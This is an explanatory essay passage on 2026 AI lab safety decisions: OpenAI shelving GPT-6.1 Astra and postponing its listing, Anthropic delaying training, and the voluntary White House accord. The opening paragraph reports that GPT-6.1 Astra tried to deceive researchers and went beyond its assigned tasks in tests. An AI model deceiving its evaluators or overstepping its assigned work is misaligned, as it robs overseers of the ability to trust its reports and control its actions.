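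OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but that in tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so the decision delayed an upgrade by weeks. Shelving the model may well have been the safe choice, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do it, because businesses don't want an AI that ignores its instructions.

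The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra is similar. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers systems that can attack well-defended targets without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which reaches the same level, to ordinary subscribers and outside developers. OpenAI charges developers half as much per unit of text as it did for the previous Terra. It kept the protections it had built for Astra. If they work, they improve safety, but they also let the company sell very dangerous abilities more widely within two months.

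OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock-market listing until 2027 may be a larger sacrifice. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was holding off while it continued its safety work. The company could still seek private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. If Anthropic's lead over the next company is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

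*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The blogger still believes the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post also mentions that Anthropic gave up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Profit alone doesn't easily explain that decision, although releasing a dangerous model could also have been very bad for business.

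Even so, these delays are small compared with the company's pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a complete six-week stop, a year at that pace would bring about 77% more progress than the year before.

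Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $260 billion based on its valuation at listing. Funds that track an international share index had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

The companies' public appeals are harder to interpret than their delays. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development. A company that sincerely feared extinction would want a rule that also stopped its rivals, but so might a company that cared only about profit, because it could then spend less without falling behind. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that a slowdown would suit the laboratories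 because each new model costs more than the last.

Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, because the authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid that problem.

Amodei has suggested that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and that the government should be able to block training or releases. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which doesn't apply to safety work. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and have companies prove their safeguards work before each further step. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects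 that only large companies could afford to comply with Amodei's proposed rules. He may be right, but rules that favour large companies can still make extinction less likely.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September appeals. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees can see systems that outsiders cannot, and many stand to lose money if development stops, so their doubts deserve more weight than another statement from a chief executive.

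Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee at each company oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement is voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. Its direct cost to companies of this size is therefore small.

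On 3 December, the White House said that the signatories had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Good auditors could provide some of the proof that companies need before they will trust one another to wait. But the accord sets no limit on the pace of development for the auditors to check.
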